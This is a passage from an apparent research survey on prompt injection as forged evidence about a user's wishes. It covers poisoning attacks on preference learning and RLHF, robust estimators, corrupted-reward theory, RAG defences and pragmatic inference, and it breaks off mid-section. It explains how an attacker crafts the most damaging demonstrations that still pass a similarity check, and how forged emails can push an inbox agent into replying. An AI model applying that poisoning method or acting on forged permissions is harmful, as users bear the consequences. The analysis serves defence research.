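Much of the other research on deceptive demonstrators is about agents that hide their own goals. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an escort driver in Paris who doesn't want observers to guess which of three destinations she is heading for. The researchers built agents that take ambiguous or apparently irrational routes, and tested them on an intention-recognition program and 69 people. The observers identified the true goal less reliably than they did for an honest agent, though it became clearer as the agent took more actions.

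*Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) describes a radar that chooses slightly worse responses so that an adversary misjudges its limits. *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) considers forest rangers whose patrols could reveal to poachers where the animals are. It proves that acting as randomly as possible, subject to a minimum level of reward, gives poor protection, because an observer who knows the rangers' full pattern of behaviour and applies the maximum-entropy method still recovers the correct ranking of all possible policies. The paper instead proposes misleading the observer by sometimes taking routes that make the wrong places look valuable.

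In all this work, the demonstrator falsifies evidence about herself to deceive an observer who is her opponent. In prompt injection, a third party instead forges evidence about the user to deceive the user's own agent. Only this second kind of deception attacks the agent's model of what its user intends.

The two also call for different defences. A driver who hides her destination has to take a longer route herself, while a forger leaves the user to bear the consequences of whatever the agent does. The driver must also reach her destination eventually, so watching for longer helps an observer catch her, but it does not help against a forger who keeps supplying the same share of a growing record.

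Alipanah also distinguishes self-interested manipulation from sabotage. Two managers who share an assistant might each exaggerate their preferences to get more of its help, but unlike saboteurs, they don't want it to perform badly.

### How false demonstrations change the average

The attacker in Alipanah's thesis tries to make the learned policy earn as little as possible under the expert's true reward. He knows how the environment works, what the expert wants and how the expert behaves. He cannot change the learning algorithm and can only supply a fraction $\delta$ of the demonstrations (the contamination rate). The learner does not know that any demonstrations are false.

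He also has to avoid looking suspicious. Alipanah requires the feature expectations of his policy, $\mu_A$, to stay close to the expert's:

$$\|\mu_A - \mu_E\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

The attacker must keep the straight-line distance between the two lists of averages no larger than $\varepsilon$. This limits only the average of the hostile demonstrations, so a single one could still look very odd.

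The effect on the learner follows in a few lines. The contaminated data have average features

$$\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-\delta)\,\mu_E + \delta\,\mu_A.$$

If the learner matches this average exactly, its policy has feature expectations $\mu_{\text{mix}}$. Multiplying by the expert's true weights $w^*$ turns features into value:

$$V(\pi_{\text{learned}}) = w^{*\top}\mu_{\text{mix}} = (1-\delta)\,V(\pi_E) + \delta\,V(\pi_A).$$

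The attacker controls only the last term, so his best strategy is to demonstrate the worst behaviour that the similarity limit allows. Alipanah shows that finding this behaviour is a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve for small environments.

Suppose the expert's policy is worth 10, the hostile policy $-20$ and a random policy 4. With 10% hostile data, the learned policy is worth

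$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-20) = 7.$$

With 50% random data it is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4$, which is also 7, so a small hostile share can do as much harm as a large random one. In this formula, hostile data do more damage only because the behaviour in them is worse.

The formula also gives an upper bound on the damage. The loss is $\delta\, w^{*\top}(\mu_E - \mu_A)$, which is at most $\delta\,\varepsilon\,\|w^*\|_2$, so halving either the contamination rate $\delta$ or the permitted distance $\varepsilon$ halves the greatest possible loss. If an attacker wants something for himself, such as a reply to his email, his gain is calculated with his weights in place of the expert's and is also proportional to $\delta$.

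A single forgery among thousands of genuine messages can still mislead an agent, because most of those messages have no bearing on the decision in question. Suppose an inbox agent has 1,000 genuine records of how its user treats newsletters, and one email about whether it may answer contract queries. If a stranger wrote that email, the contamination rate is about 0.1% across everything the agent has read, but 100% for contract queries.

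### Two grid worlds

Alipanah tested the attack in two simulated environments. The first, CliffWorld, is a small grid in which the agent has to walk past a cliff to reach a goal. The agent gains 10 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for stepping into the cliff and loses 1 for every move. Each run lasts ten steps, which leaves little time to recover from a mistake. Each dataset contained 1,000 demonstrations, and Alipanah replaced some of the expert's with either hostile or random ones. The random demonstrations had to stay within the same distance of the expert's averages as the hostile ones, which makes the comparison fairer than one with unrestricted noise.

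In CliffWorld, 10% hostile data did about as much harm as 50% random data. *Exploiting Demonstration Vulnerabilities* (Alipanah and Pant, 2025), a poster on the experiment, reports that the hostile data lowered average return by about 10 points. The return fell almost linearly as either the contamination rate or the permitted distance from the expert's averages grew. An attacker who had to imitate those averages closely did little harm, even when controlling a large share of the data. These results roughly match the formula's predictions.

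It is less clear how much more harm hostile data does than random data. Alipanah also writes that hostile data reduced performance by up to three times more than the same share of random data. If harm grew in exact proportion to contamination, the comparison between 10% and 50% would imply a factor of about five. Either harm is only roughly proportional to contamination, or the two summaries describe different settings.

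Four Rooms, the second environment, is larger, and the agent must navigate narrow passages between rooms. Runs last 50 steps. The agent gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 3 for entering a hazardous square and 1 for each move. Performance held up except at the highest contamination rates and permitted distances, though hostile data still did more harm than random data. Alipanah attributes the difference from the first environment to the larger space, longer runs and milder penalties. All three changed together, so the experiment cannot show which of them protected the learner. The permitted distances are also not directly comparable between the two environments, because longer runs produce larger feature totals.

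Alipanah also looked for a way to detect the false demonstrations. Alipanah used a neural network to compress each trajectory into a short list of numbers, without labeling which trajectories were hostile, and plotted the results. The expert and hostile trajectories formed clearly separate groups in Four Rooms but overlapped in CliffWorld, where the attack did more damage. These plots are preliminary evidence about detection, and the attacker had not tried to evade this network.

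The attacks are a worst case in one respect, because they assume the attacker knows exactly what the user wants, and few real attackers do. They also cover only small environments and one family of algorithms. An earlier result on teaching suggests that this family is easy to steer. *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) studied a learner that updates after each demonstration. A teacher with full knowledge of the learner can bring it close to the right answer, with the number of demonstrations growing only as the logarithm of the accuracy required. The paper suggests that a hostile teacher could exploit the same responsiveness, but it did not test this.

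### Matching the average or maximising the reward

The formula requires a learned policy that matches the contaminated average exactly. Such a policy always exists. With 10% contamination, for example, the agent could copy the expert in nine runs out of ten and the attacker in the tenth. In the experiments, however, Alipanah trained a new policy from scratch to maximize the inferred reward, and that policy need not match the average.

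A case with one decision shows how much this can matter. Suppose the only feature is whether the agent replies to a contract email. The user never replies, and the hostile demonstrations always do. With 10% contamination, a learner that matches the average replies 10% of the time. The maximum-entropy weight on replying is

$$w = \ln\frac{0.1}{0.9} \approx -2.2.$$

The weight is negative, so a policy that maximises the inferred reward never replies, and the attack achieves nothing.

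Suppose the user replies to 45% of these emails, for reasons that the features do not capture. Adding 10% hostile data raises the average to $0.9 \times 45\% + 10\% = 50.5\%$. The weight becomes slightly positive, and the new policy replies to every email. A learner that matched the average would change its reply rate by only 5.5 percentage points. Maximising the inferred reward can erase a small error or turn it into a complete reversal, depending on how close the average in the honest data was to the threshold.

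The nearly straight decline in CliffWorld suggests that the formula works fairly well there. However, the formula is not guaranteed to hold for agents that optimise what they infer, and a designer who knows only the contamination rate cannot tell which of these outcomes to expect.

### Small errors in the model of the human

False demonstrations and ordinary human error can both make a learner's assumptions about its demonstrator wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how far such wrong assumptions distort the inferred reward. They compared the human's true policy $\pi^*$ with the policy $\tilde\pi$ that the learner assumes, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of each action's probability under $\pi^*$ divided by its probability under $\tilde\pi$, then averages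 over the human's actions. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree.

The paper's first result applies to any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model of human behaviour and any dataset. In every such case, there is a possible human whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model and whose most likely actions are exactly those in the data, but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

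In one example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. High numbers are rewarding if a parameter $\theta$ is near 1, and low numbers are rewarding if it is near 0. The learner sees her choose 1 and infers that $\theta$ is near 1. In fact $\theta$ is near 0, and she chose 1 because, when $\theta$ is near 0, she greatly overestimates the value of a tiny range of numbers around 1. The range is so narrow that her overall behaviour hardly differs from what the learner's model predicts.

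Their second result is more hopeful. If both policies are strongly log-concave in the reward parameters, the expected error has a limit proportional to the error in the model:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|_2^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\big].$$

Here $\theta^*$ and $\tilde\theta$ are the true and inferred parameters, and $c$ measures how strongly the policies curve. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states $s$ that the human visits. Roughly, the condition rules out a person whose liking for an action falls and then rises again as some reward increases. Many natural policies satisfy it, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem where it fails.

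The prediction held in tests on simulated people who were short-sighted or overestimated their control, and in a spacecraft-landing game with demonstrations from ten real people. In each case, the error in the inferred reward shrank as the model of the human improved. Each test had only one unknown reward parameter, so the pattern is less certain to hold when a learner has to infer many preferences at once.

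Hong and colleagues consider their bad case unlikely in practice because it requires an adversarial construction. That is reasonable when the errors are natural human ones, which aren't designed to mislead the learner. But if an attacker writes some of the data, we should expect him to construct such a case by making the user's record look as though she had a strange bias.

The hopeful result does not automatically carry over to such a record. To the learner, contaminated data look like the work of one person who follows the policy $(1-\delta)\pi_E + \delta\pi_A$. When $\delta$ is small, this policy can be very close to the user's own, but it will often fail the log-concavity condition. If the user would almost never take a certain action under some values of $\theta$, the condition requires the action's probability to keep falling steeply as $\theta$ moves further in the direction that makes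 the action less likely. In the contaminated record the probability levels off, because the attacker takes the action whatever the user wants. Better models of human error should therefore help an agent learn from its user's genuine behaviour, but they are not guaranteed to help once a stranger can add to the record.

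## Which robust methods of learning preferences could protect an agent?

A learner can defend against false records without modeling the person who forged them. Robust statistical methods are designed to produce estimates that false records can't shift far, whatever they contain. The methods require only that these records make up a limited share of the data.

### Why a median survives what ruins a mean

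The standard description of such data comes from the statistician Peter Huber, who published it in 1964. Each observation comes from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Z,$$

where $P$ is the genuine distribution, $Z$ can be anything at all, and $\varepsilon$ is the contamination rate. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations*, use a harsher version. Their adversary chooses which records to change, up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ below one half, and replaces them with whatever he likes.

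Suppose an agent infers from nine past bookings what its user will pay for a hotel room. The prices in dollars are 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 110, 115 and 120, so the mean and the median are both 105. An attacker who changes the 90 to 5,000 raises the mean to about 651, and a larger false price would raise it further. The median rises only to 110. Even if the attacker replaces the four lowest prices with very high ones, the median is 120, which the user has paid before. An attacker who replaces five prices controls the median too.

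A median gives less protection when the evidence is yes-or-no choices, because it amounts to a majority vote. For the user who replies to 45% of contract emails, an attacker can flip the majority if 10% of the data is hostile, and the same share was enough against the maximum-entropy learner.

### Copying a user whose record is contaminated

Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions without inferring a reward. It picks the policy with the lowest average penalty $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$, which is large when the policy gives a low probability to an action the demonstrator took. Because the penalty is an average, a few hostile records can account for most of it.

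Liu and colleagues replace the average with a median of means. Their algorithm shuffles the records into batches and averages the penalty within each batch. It then compares every candidate policy $\pi$ with every rival $\pi'$ in the median batch:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\pi'}\;\operatorname{median}_j\big(\ell_j(\pi)-\ell_j(\pi')\big).$$

Here $\ell_j$ is the average penalty in batch $j$. The winner is the policy that no rival beats by much.

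At a contamination rate of $\varepsilon$, each batch may hold at most $1/(3\varepsilon)$ records. $N$ records therefore make at least $3\varepsilon N$ batches, and the attacker's $\varepsilon N$ records can spoil at most a third of them, so most batches stay clean. At 10% contamination, a batch can hold up to three records. Liu and colleagues define the problem for any rate below one half, but their guarantee cannot apply above one third, where a batch would have to hold less than one record.

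The guarantee also assumes that the expert's true policy is on a finite list $\Pi$ of candidates. With high probability, the average squared distance between the learned and true policies is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N} + \tau,$$

where $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of failure and $\tau$ is the final value of the objective. More data shrinks the first term. But $\tau$ includes a part proportional to $\varepsilon$, which remains however long the record grows.

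Liu and colleagues tested a simplified version on four simulated robots, replacing up to 20% of 60,000 recorded actions with extreme or random values. The robust learner did nearly as well as one that copied clean data, while ordinary cloning failed badly. The false actions were not tailored to the defence, so the results are weaker evidence of protection against an attacker who knows how the defence works.

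Another approach finds bad demonstrations and gives them less weight. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) gives each demonstration a weight between 0 and 1. The weights must add up to $M$, the minimum number of demonstrations the designer trusts. For any set of weights, the algorithm finds the most random policy that matches the weighted features. It then shifts weight towards demonstrations that add the least entropy (disorder), on the theory that false ones add more.

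In a five-by-five grid, the algorithm gave the hostile demonstrations no weight. It could also identify random demonstrations when they outnumbered the correct ones. But in two standard control tasks, its performance fell to about that of a random policy once most demonstrations were hostile. Low entropy indicates consistency rather than honesty, so an attacker who repeats the same false behavior can appear more consistent than a user whose habits vary.

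Liu and colleagues criticise a related method that weights each record by its probability under the current policy. If false records get a high weight early, the next round reinforces them, and a genuine record that fits the policy poorly loses influence. For an agent, that might be the only record of the user asking it to confirm a contract.

*Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) trains a classifier to distinguish a reference set of clean trajectories from the main dataset. It then weights each trajectory by $d/(1-d)$, where $d$ is the classifier's probability that the trajectory belongs to the reference set. This works only if someone already knows where the reference set came from.

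### Learning from corrupted comparisons

Developers train language models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, a process they call reinforcement learning from human feedback. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study what happens when an attacker can inspect a finished set of comparisons and alter a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. He may change the verdicts, the descriptions of what people compared, or both. In an honest comparison, the probability that a person prefers trajectory $\tau_1$ to $\tau_0$ is

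$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_0) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\tau_1)-r(\tau_0))}},$$

where $r$ is the total reward.

The method first fits the reward to the $1-\varepsilon$ share of comparisons that fit it best. It does this by fitting a reward, setting aside the worst-fitting comparisons, refitting to the rest, and repeating until the fit stops improving.

Where the data don't cover every kind of behaviour, this estimate may be far from the truth. The algorithm therefore builds a confidence set $\Theta$ of all the rewards that explain the data nearly as well, with an allowance that grows with $\varepsilon$. It then solves

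$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\;\max_{\pi}\;\big[V^{\pi}(\theta)-V^{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta)\big],$$

where $V^\pi(\theta)$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $\theta$, and $V^{\mathrm{ref}}(\theta)$ is the value of some fixed reference policy. In other words, it finds the reward under which even the best policy gains least over the reference, and plans for that reward. In the problems Mandal and colleagues consider, this amounts to choosing the policy with the best worst case, a strategy known as pessimism.

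How well this works depends on what the data cover. If the comparisons vary in every direction of the feature space, the loss is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$. If they cover only what a good policy would do, the bound grows as $\varepsilon^{1/4}$, or as $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ under a further coverage condition. At 1% contamination these factors are 0.01, 0.32 and 0.1, and each is multiplied by terms that depend on the task's length and the number of features.

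The proofs also require a lot of data. For the $\varepsilon^{1/4}$ result, the number of comparisons needed grows as $d^5/\varepsilon^3$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten features and 10% contamination, that is 100 million before any other factors. A practical system might need far fewer, but Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave the fine-tuning of language models to future work.

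Later work also assumes limited corruption. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) adapts a method that trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and assumes the attacker can reverse only a fixed number of verdicts. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study a learner that receives one comparison per episode, with at most $C$ false verdicts in $K$ episodes. Their bound on its total loss has one part that grows as $\sqrt{K}$, which is present even without false verdicts, and another proportional to $C$. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks towards zero if $C$ stays fixed, but it may not if the attacker keeps corrupting the same share of verdicts.

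Ni and Lai's learner focuses on the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. In their bound, the term for learning grows as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, while the term for corruption grows as $1/\alpha$. Moving from the ordinary average to the worst 5% of outcomes multiplies the learning term by about 4.5 and the corruption term by 20. These are upper limits, not measured harm, but they suggest that focusing on rare disasters can make a learner easier to corrupt.

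A single contributor can also strongly influence a subject that nobody else cares about. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider $k$ people who supply comparisons and may lie to get a policy they prefer. One liar can make an existing method perform almost arbitrarily badly by exaggerating a preference about a feature that is irrelevant to everyone. They propose estimating each person's preferences separately and taking the median, which under certain assumptions leaves people almost nothing to gain by lying. Without those assumptions, any method that completely removes the incentive to lie achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible average benefit in the worst case.

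### Imperfect demonstrators and dishonest ones

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, keep every reward that is consistent with the evidence instead of choosing the likeliest. For each demonstrator $k$, the designer declares a number $g_k$, the most by which that person's behaviour could fall short of the best possible. The feasible rewards are those that satisfy every declaration:

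$$\mathcal{R} = \bigcap_{k}\Big\{\, r : \max_\pi V^\pi(r) - V^{\pi_k}(r) \le g_k \Big\}.$$

Each additional demonstrator can only shrink this set. Several people who are each competent at a different part of the task can therefore reveal a goal that none of them achieves alone. Kim and colleagues tested this in a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the error in the recovered reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. A maximum-entropy learner's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550.

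Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was also trained on demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. It preferred the right response to a nearly right one 63.7% of the time when trained on one demonstrator and 75.2% when trained on all five.

The theory requires the declared bounds to be true. Suppose how much a user values speed over confidentiality is measured from 0 to 1, and the true value is 0.5. One assistant's record is consistent with values from 0.2 to 0.6 and another's with values from 0.4 to 0.9, which leaves 0.4 to 0.6. If a forged record is consistent only with values above 0.55, the remaining range shrinks to between 0.55 and 0.6, which looks precise but excludes the true value.

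One false record is enough to corrupt an intersection, whereas a median tolerates nearly half its data being false. A designer could safely include a stranger's record by declaring the largest possible shortfall for it, but the record would then rule nothing out. To choose $g_k$, the designer must decide in advance how far to trust each author. Kim and colleagues offer only a tuning procedure for cases where the bounds are unknown.

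### When any signal may be corrupt

All these methods limit the corruption in some way, and *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows why they must. In its model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only the output of a corruption function applied to that reward. One example is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

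If any corruption is possible, then for every world with true reward $R$ there is another with true reward $1-R$ and a corruption function that produces the same readings, so the agent must behave identically in both. The robot, for example, cannot rule out that the shower is good and its readings everywhere else are false. Over $t$ steps, the agent's true rewards in the two worlds add up to $t$, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues conclude that every policy has a worst-case regret (shortfall from the best policy) of at least half the maximum.

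Limiting the number of corrupt states is not enough either. In one construction with at most two corrupt states, a Bayesian agent that treats reward readings only as evidence can still have an average regret of $1-1/n$ per step, where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The agent can observe a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never sees evidence against a false reading.

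The remedy is to let the agent learn about each state from several others. Everitt and colleagues prove that if at most $q$ sources are corrupt, the agent can learn the true reward when every state has either one source known to be safe or more than $2q$ sources in total. In the second case, most sources are always uncorrupted, so the majority gives the true reward. Three sources are enough if at most one is corrupt, and seven are enough if at most three are.

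In the contract emails, the only evidence that permission was given is the email that claims it. Other emails would help only if the attacker did not write them too, and someone who can send one email can usually send several. Everitt and colleagues consider their limit on corrupt sources natural for faulty sensors, but suggest that human errors need other assumptions. The limit fits a deliberate attacker even less well, because he can create as many apparent sources as he needs.

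### Counting evidence in an agent's context

An agent may have one message from its user and nine documents from other people. If an attacker wrote six of the documents, the contamination rate across all ten texts is 60%, which is more than any median can tolerate.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) explain in *Learning from Untrusted Data* why no estimator can give one reliable answer when half the data are false. The false half may look exactly like the genuine half except for a shift in its average, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. But a learner can sometimes produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is nearly right, and then use a few verified data points to pick out that answer. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of verified points needed to grow only as $\log m$ for a list of $m$ answers.

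This is a good formal argument for tracking provenance, since a small amount of evidence of known origin can make a large amount of doubtful evidence usable. But the verified evidence has to be relevant to the disputed question. The user's request for a summary certainly came from her, but it doesn't mention replies, so it can't settle whether she agreed to them. The theorems also concern many comparable samples from one distribution, and an invoice, a newsletter and a contract are hardly comparable.

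Counting works better when many documents answer the same factual question. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) applies it to language models that look up texts before answering. The method divides the texts into separate groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and combines the answers, so a few corrupt texts can spoil only a few answers.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) instead forms every possible subset of texts of a given size and looks for the region where most subsets agree in meaning. Its guarantee requires more than half of the subsets to be clean, or free of poisoned texts. Eight texts form 56 subsets of three. With one poisoned text, 35 of them are clean, but with two, only 20 are. At these settings, the guarantee fails when only a quarter of the texts are poisoned.

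The method can still do well in practice. With 20% of the texts poisoned, attacks on one set of search questions succeeded 1% of the time, and the model answered 71% of questions correctly. But Tan and colleagues designed it to resist false information, not prompt injection. Perhaps two people know whether a user has agreed to let her agent reply, so the agent can't check this against thousands of independent pages, as it could the name of the world's highest mountain.

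*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) weights documents by signals that are hard for an adversary to manipulate, such as search engine rank. An inbox has no such ranking, so the weights would have to come from provenance. If only the user's own chat and records that she alone can edit count as evidence of what she has permitted, the contamination rate that matters is the rate at which attackers forge those sources, regardless of how many emails they send.

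That filter may leave only one or two items, which is too few for a median to protect the agent. Nearly all the protection in a single session therefore comes from the filter. Robust estimators help more when an agent learns a habit, such as how much its user spends on hotels, from hundreds of entries in a channel that is usually trustworthy.

### Pessimism about what the user wants

Pessimism carries over better because it needs only a list of plausible intents and the loss each action would cause under each one, rather than many samples. The table applies it to the contract emails. As before, an unwanted reply does nine times the damage of a missing one, and the figures are illustrative.

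| Action | Loss if she wants only a summary | Loss if she wants replies sent | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Summarise and save an unsent draft | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summarise and reply | 9 | 0 | 9 |

A pessimistic agent saves the draft and will not send a reply as long as "she wants only a summary" remains on its list of possibilities. It does not use probabilities, so a forged claim that raises the probability of permission from 5% to 51% does not change its decision.

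An attacker can still try to get that intent removed from the list by passing off his own sentence as the user's, and pessimism gives no protection when only one intent is left. He can also exaggerate the harm of not replying. If the agent believes that a missing reply would cause a loss of 25 and that a draft would come too late, replying has the smallest worst-case loss. The agent should therefore not use evidence that an outsider could have written to remove an intent or to set the size of a loss.

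The list of possible intents must not be too long either, because an agent that took every conceivable intent seriously would have no basis for choosing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shows that when the set of possible rewards is large enough and the agent cannot learn more, every policy loses at least half its value in the worst case.

The losses in the table are regrets, which measure how much worse each action is than the best one for that intent. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) defines the corresponding rule, minimax regret, as choosing the policy whose largest regret over the feasible rewards is smallest. A rule based on raw outcomes can be overly cautious. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) gives an example in which such a rule rejects a policy that succeeds whenever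 success is possible. If the user may already have lost the contract whatever the agent does, that terrible outcome could dominate a comparison of raw outcomes, but it adds nothing to any action's regret because no action can avoid it.

The reference policy in Mandal and colleagues' method suggests a stricter rule. If the reference policy is to do exactly what the user asked, the agent departs from it only when doing so would be no worse under any plausible intent. Such an agent would not even save the draft, because a user who wanted only a summary would find the saved draft a slight nuisance.

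Pessimism does little harm here, but it does much more for the agent that handles travel refunds. Suppose 100 requests arrive with notes of approval, 95 genuine and 5 forged, and that a wrongful refusal is a loss of 1 and a wrongful payment a loss of 9. If the agent cannot tell genuine notes from forged ones, any request might be unapproved, so a pessimistic agent refuses them all and loses 95. An agent that believed every note would lose 45. With the lookup of approvals that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest, even a pessimistic agent could pay the 95 genuine requests and refuse the 5 forged ones.

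## How does pragmatic inference recover what a user means, and whom does it trust?

A user who asks her agent to summarize her contract emails gives it a single sentence, which is far too little data for a median or any other robust estimator. People learn a good deal from single sentences through pragmatic inference, which is working out what a speaker means from their likely aims and their choice of those words over others. This can help an agent notice that a planted claim doesn't fit its user's request. But pragmatic inference usually assumes that the speaker wants to be understood and is telling the truth, which is risky to assume about a stranger's email.

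### Grice's cooperative principle

The philosopher Paul Grice presented the classic account in lectures at Harvard in 1967. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, argued that conversations are normally cooperative efforts, and that people expect each remark to serve the conversation's accepted purpose. He called this the cooperative principle. Under it he listed more specific maxims in four categories:

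- **Quantity:** give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.
- **Quality:** do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- **Relation:** be relevant.
- **Manner:** be clear, brief and orderly.

Suppose a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner. She hasn't said that the garage is open, but her answer would be irrelevant if she thought it was shut, so the driver concludes that it is open, or at least may be. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature. A speaker can also imply something by leaving information out. In another of Grice's examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's good English and regular attendance. The reader knows the teacher could have said more, and concludes that he thinks the student is no good at philosophy.

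Many everyday requests depend on the same reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" The hearer normally closes the door instead of answering yes.

To draw an implicature, the hearer has to presume that the speaker is cooperating. Grice knew that this presumption can fail, since a speaker may openly decline to cooperate or may quietly break a maxim and so mislead the hearer. For a time he was attracted to the idea that the presumption rests on something like a contract between people with a common aim, such as two people mending a car, but he found that too many exchanges, such as letter writing, did not fit. Many emails also come from people who share no aim with the reader.

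### The Rational Speech Act model

Michael Frank and Noah Goodman turned this reasoning into a probability model in 2012. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) describes its three layers. As before, $t$ is what the user wants and $u$ is what she says.

The first layer is a literal listener, $L_0$, who knows only what the words mean:

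$$P_{L_0}(t \mid u) \;\propto\; P_{L_0}(t)\,[\![u]\!](t).$$

Here $[\![u]\!](t)$ is 1 if the words literally fit $t$ and 0 if they don't. The second layer is a speaker, $S_1$, who prefers words that would lead the literal listener to the right answer:

$$P_{S_1}(u \mid t) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(\alpha\,[\log P_{L_0}(t \mid u) - C(u)]\big).$$

$C(u)$ is the cost of saying $u$, such as the effort of a longer sentence. The number $\alpha$ measures how consistently the speaker picks the best option. The third layer is a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, who reasons backwards from the words to the speaker's reasons for choosing them:

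$$P_{L_1}(t \mid u) \;\propto\; P_{L_1}(t)\,P_{S_1}(u \mid t).$$

This last line is Bayes' rule again, with a model of the speaker supplying the likelihood.

Suppose the user wants either a summary only, or a summary and replies to the senders. She can say "summarise my contract emails" or "summarise my contract emails and reply to them". The short request literally fits both wishes, since someone who wants both things does want a summary. The long request fits only the second. With equal priors, no costs and $\alpha = 1$, the model gives these probabilities:

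| Step | Summary only | Summary and replies |
|---|---|---|
| Literal listener, after the short request | 50% | 50% |
| Literal listener, after the long request | 0% | 100% |
| Chance that a speaker with this wish makes the short request | 100% | 33% |
| Chance that a speaker with this wish makes the long request | 0% | 67% |
| Pragmatic listener, after the short request | 75% | 25% |
| Pragmatic listener, after the long request | 0% | 100% |

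A user who wants replies is twice as likely to make the long request as the short one, because the long request is certain to be understood and the short one has an even chance of being misunderstood. When the agent receives the short request, the likelihood ratio for "replies" over "summary only" is therefore one third.

The 5% prior in the contract-email example could have come from the share of users with a full inbox who want replies sent. If that share is 3 in 22, or about 14%, the short request lowers the probability to exactly 5%.

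How strongly her silence suggests that she doesn't want replies depends on how likely she would be to mention them if she did. With $\alpha = 4$, a user who wanted replies would leave them out of her request only one time in 17, so her silence lowers the probability that she wants them from 14% to about 1%. If $\alpha$ is 1 and the longer sentence takes enough extra effort ($C \approx 0.69$), she would leave them out half the time, and the probability falls only to about 7%.

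Frank and Goodman's original example had a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A listener who hears only the word "blue" should favour the blue square by 60% to 40%, because a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle". Scontras and colleagues point out that a listener who makes this inference will still pick the circle if their prior for it is strong enough.

### From words to goals

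*Cooperative language-guided inverse plan search* (CLIPS) applies this approach to an assistant that both watches a person work and listens to her. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) start from an assistance game in which only the human knows the goal $g$. They assume that she makes a joint plan for herself and the assistant, follows her own part, and occasionally mentions some of the assistant's part.

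For every possible goal, a planning program computes a joint policy $\pi$. Actions that make the goal cheaper to reach are exponentially more likely under this policy:

$$\pi(a^h, a^r \mid s) \;\propto\; \exp\!\big(-\beta\,\hat Q_\pi(s, a^h, a^r)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the state of the world, $a^h$ and $a^r$ are the actions of the human and the assistant, $\hat Q_\pi$ is the estimated cost of reaching the goal after those actions, and $\beta$ measures how well the human plans. The model assumes that when she speaks, she picks a few important upcoming actions from the plan and puts them into words. A language model estimates how likely she would be to say what the assistant heard, given those actions. This estimate covers only the phrasing, and the planner handles the reasoning about goals.

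The assistant then updates its belief:

$$P(g, \pi \mid \text{evidence}) \;\propto\; P(g,\pi)\prod_t P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\; P(u_t \mid s_t, \pi)\; P(a^h_t \mid s_t, \pi).$$

The three factors in the product cover changes in the world, what the human said (or that she said nothing) and what she did. The assistant's own actions don't count as evidence of her goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that if they did, the assistant could take its not having moved yet as a sign that she didn't need help.

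Finally, the assistant chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals she might have:

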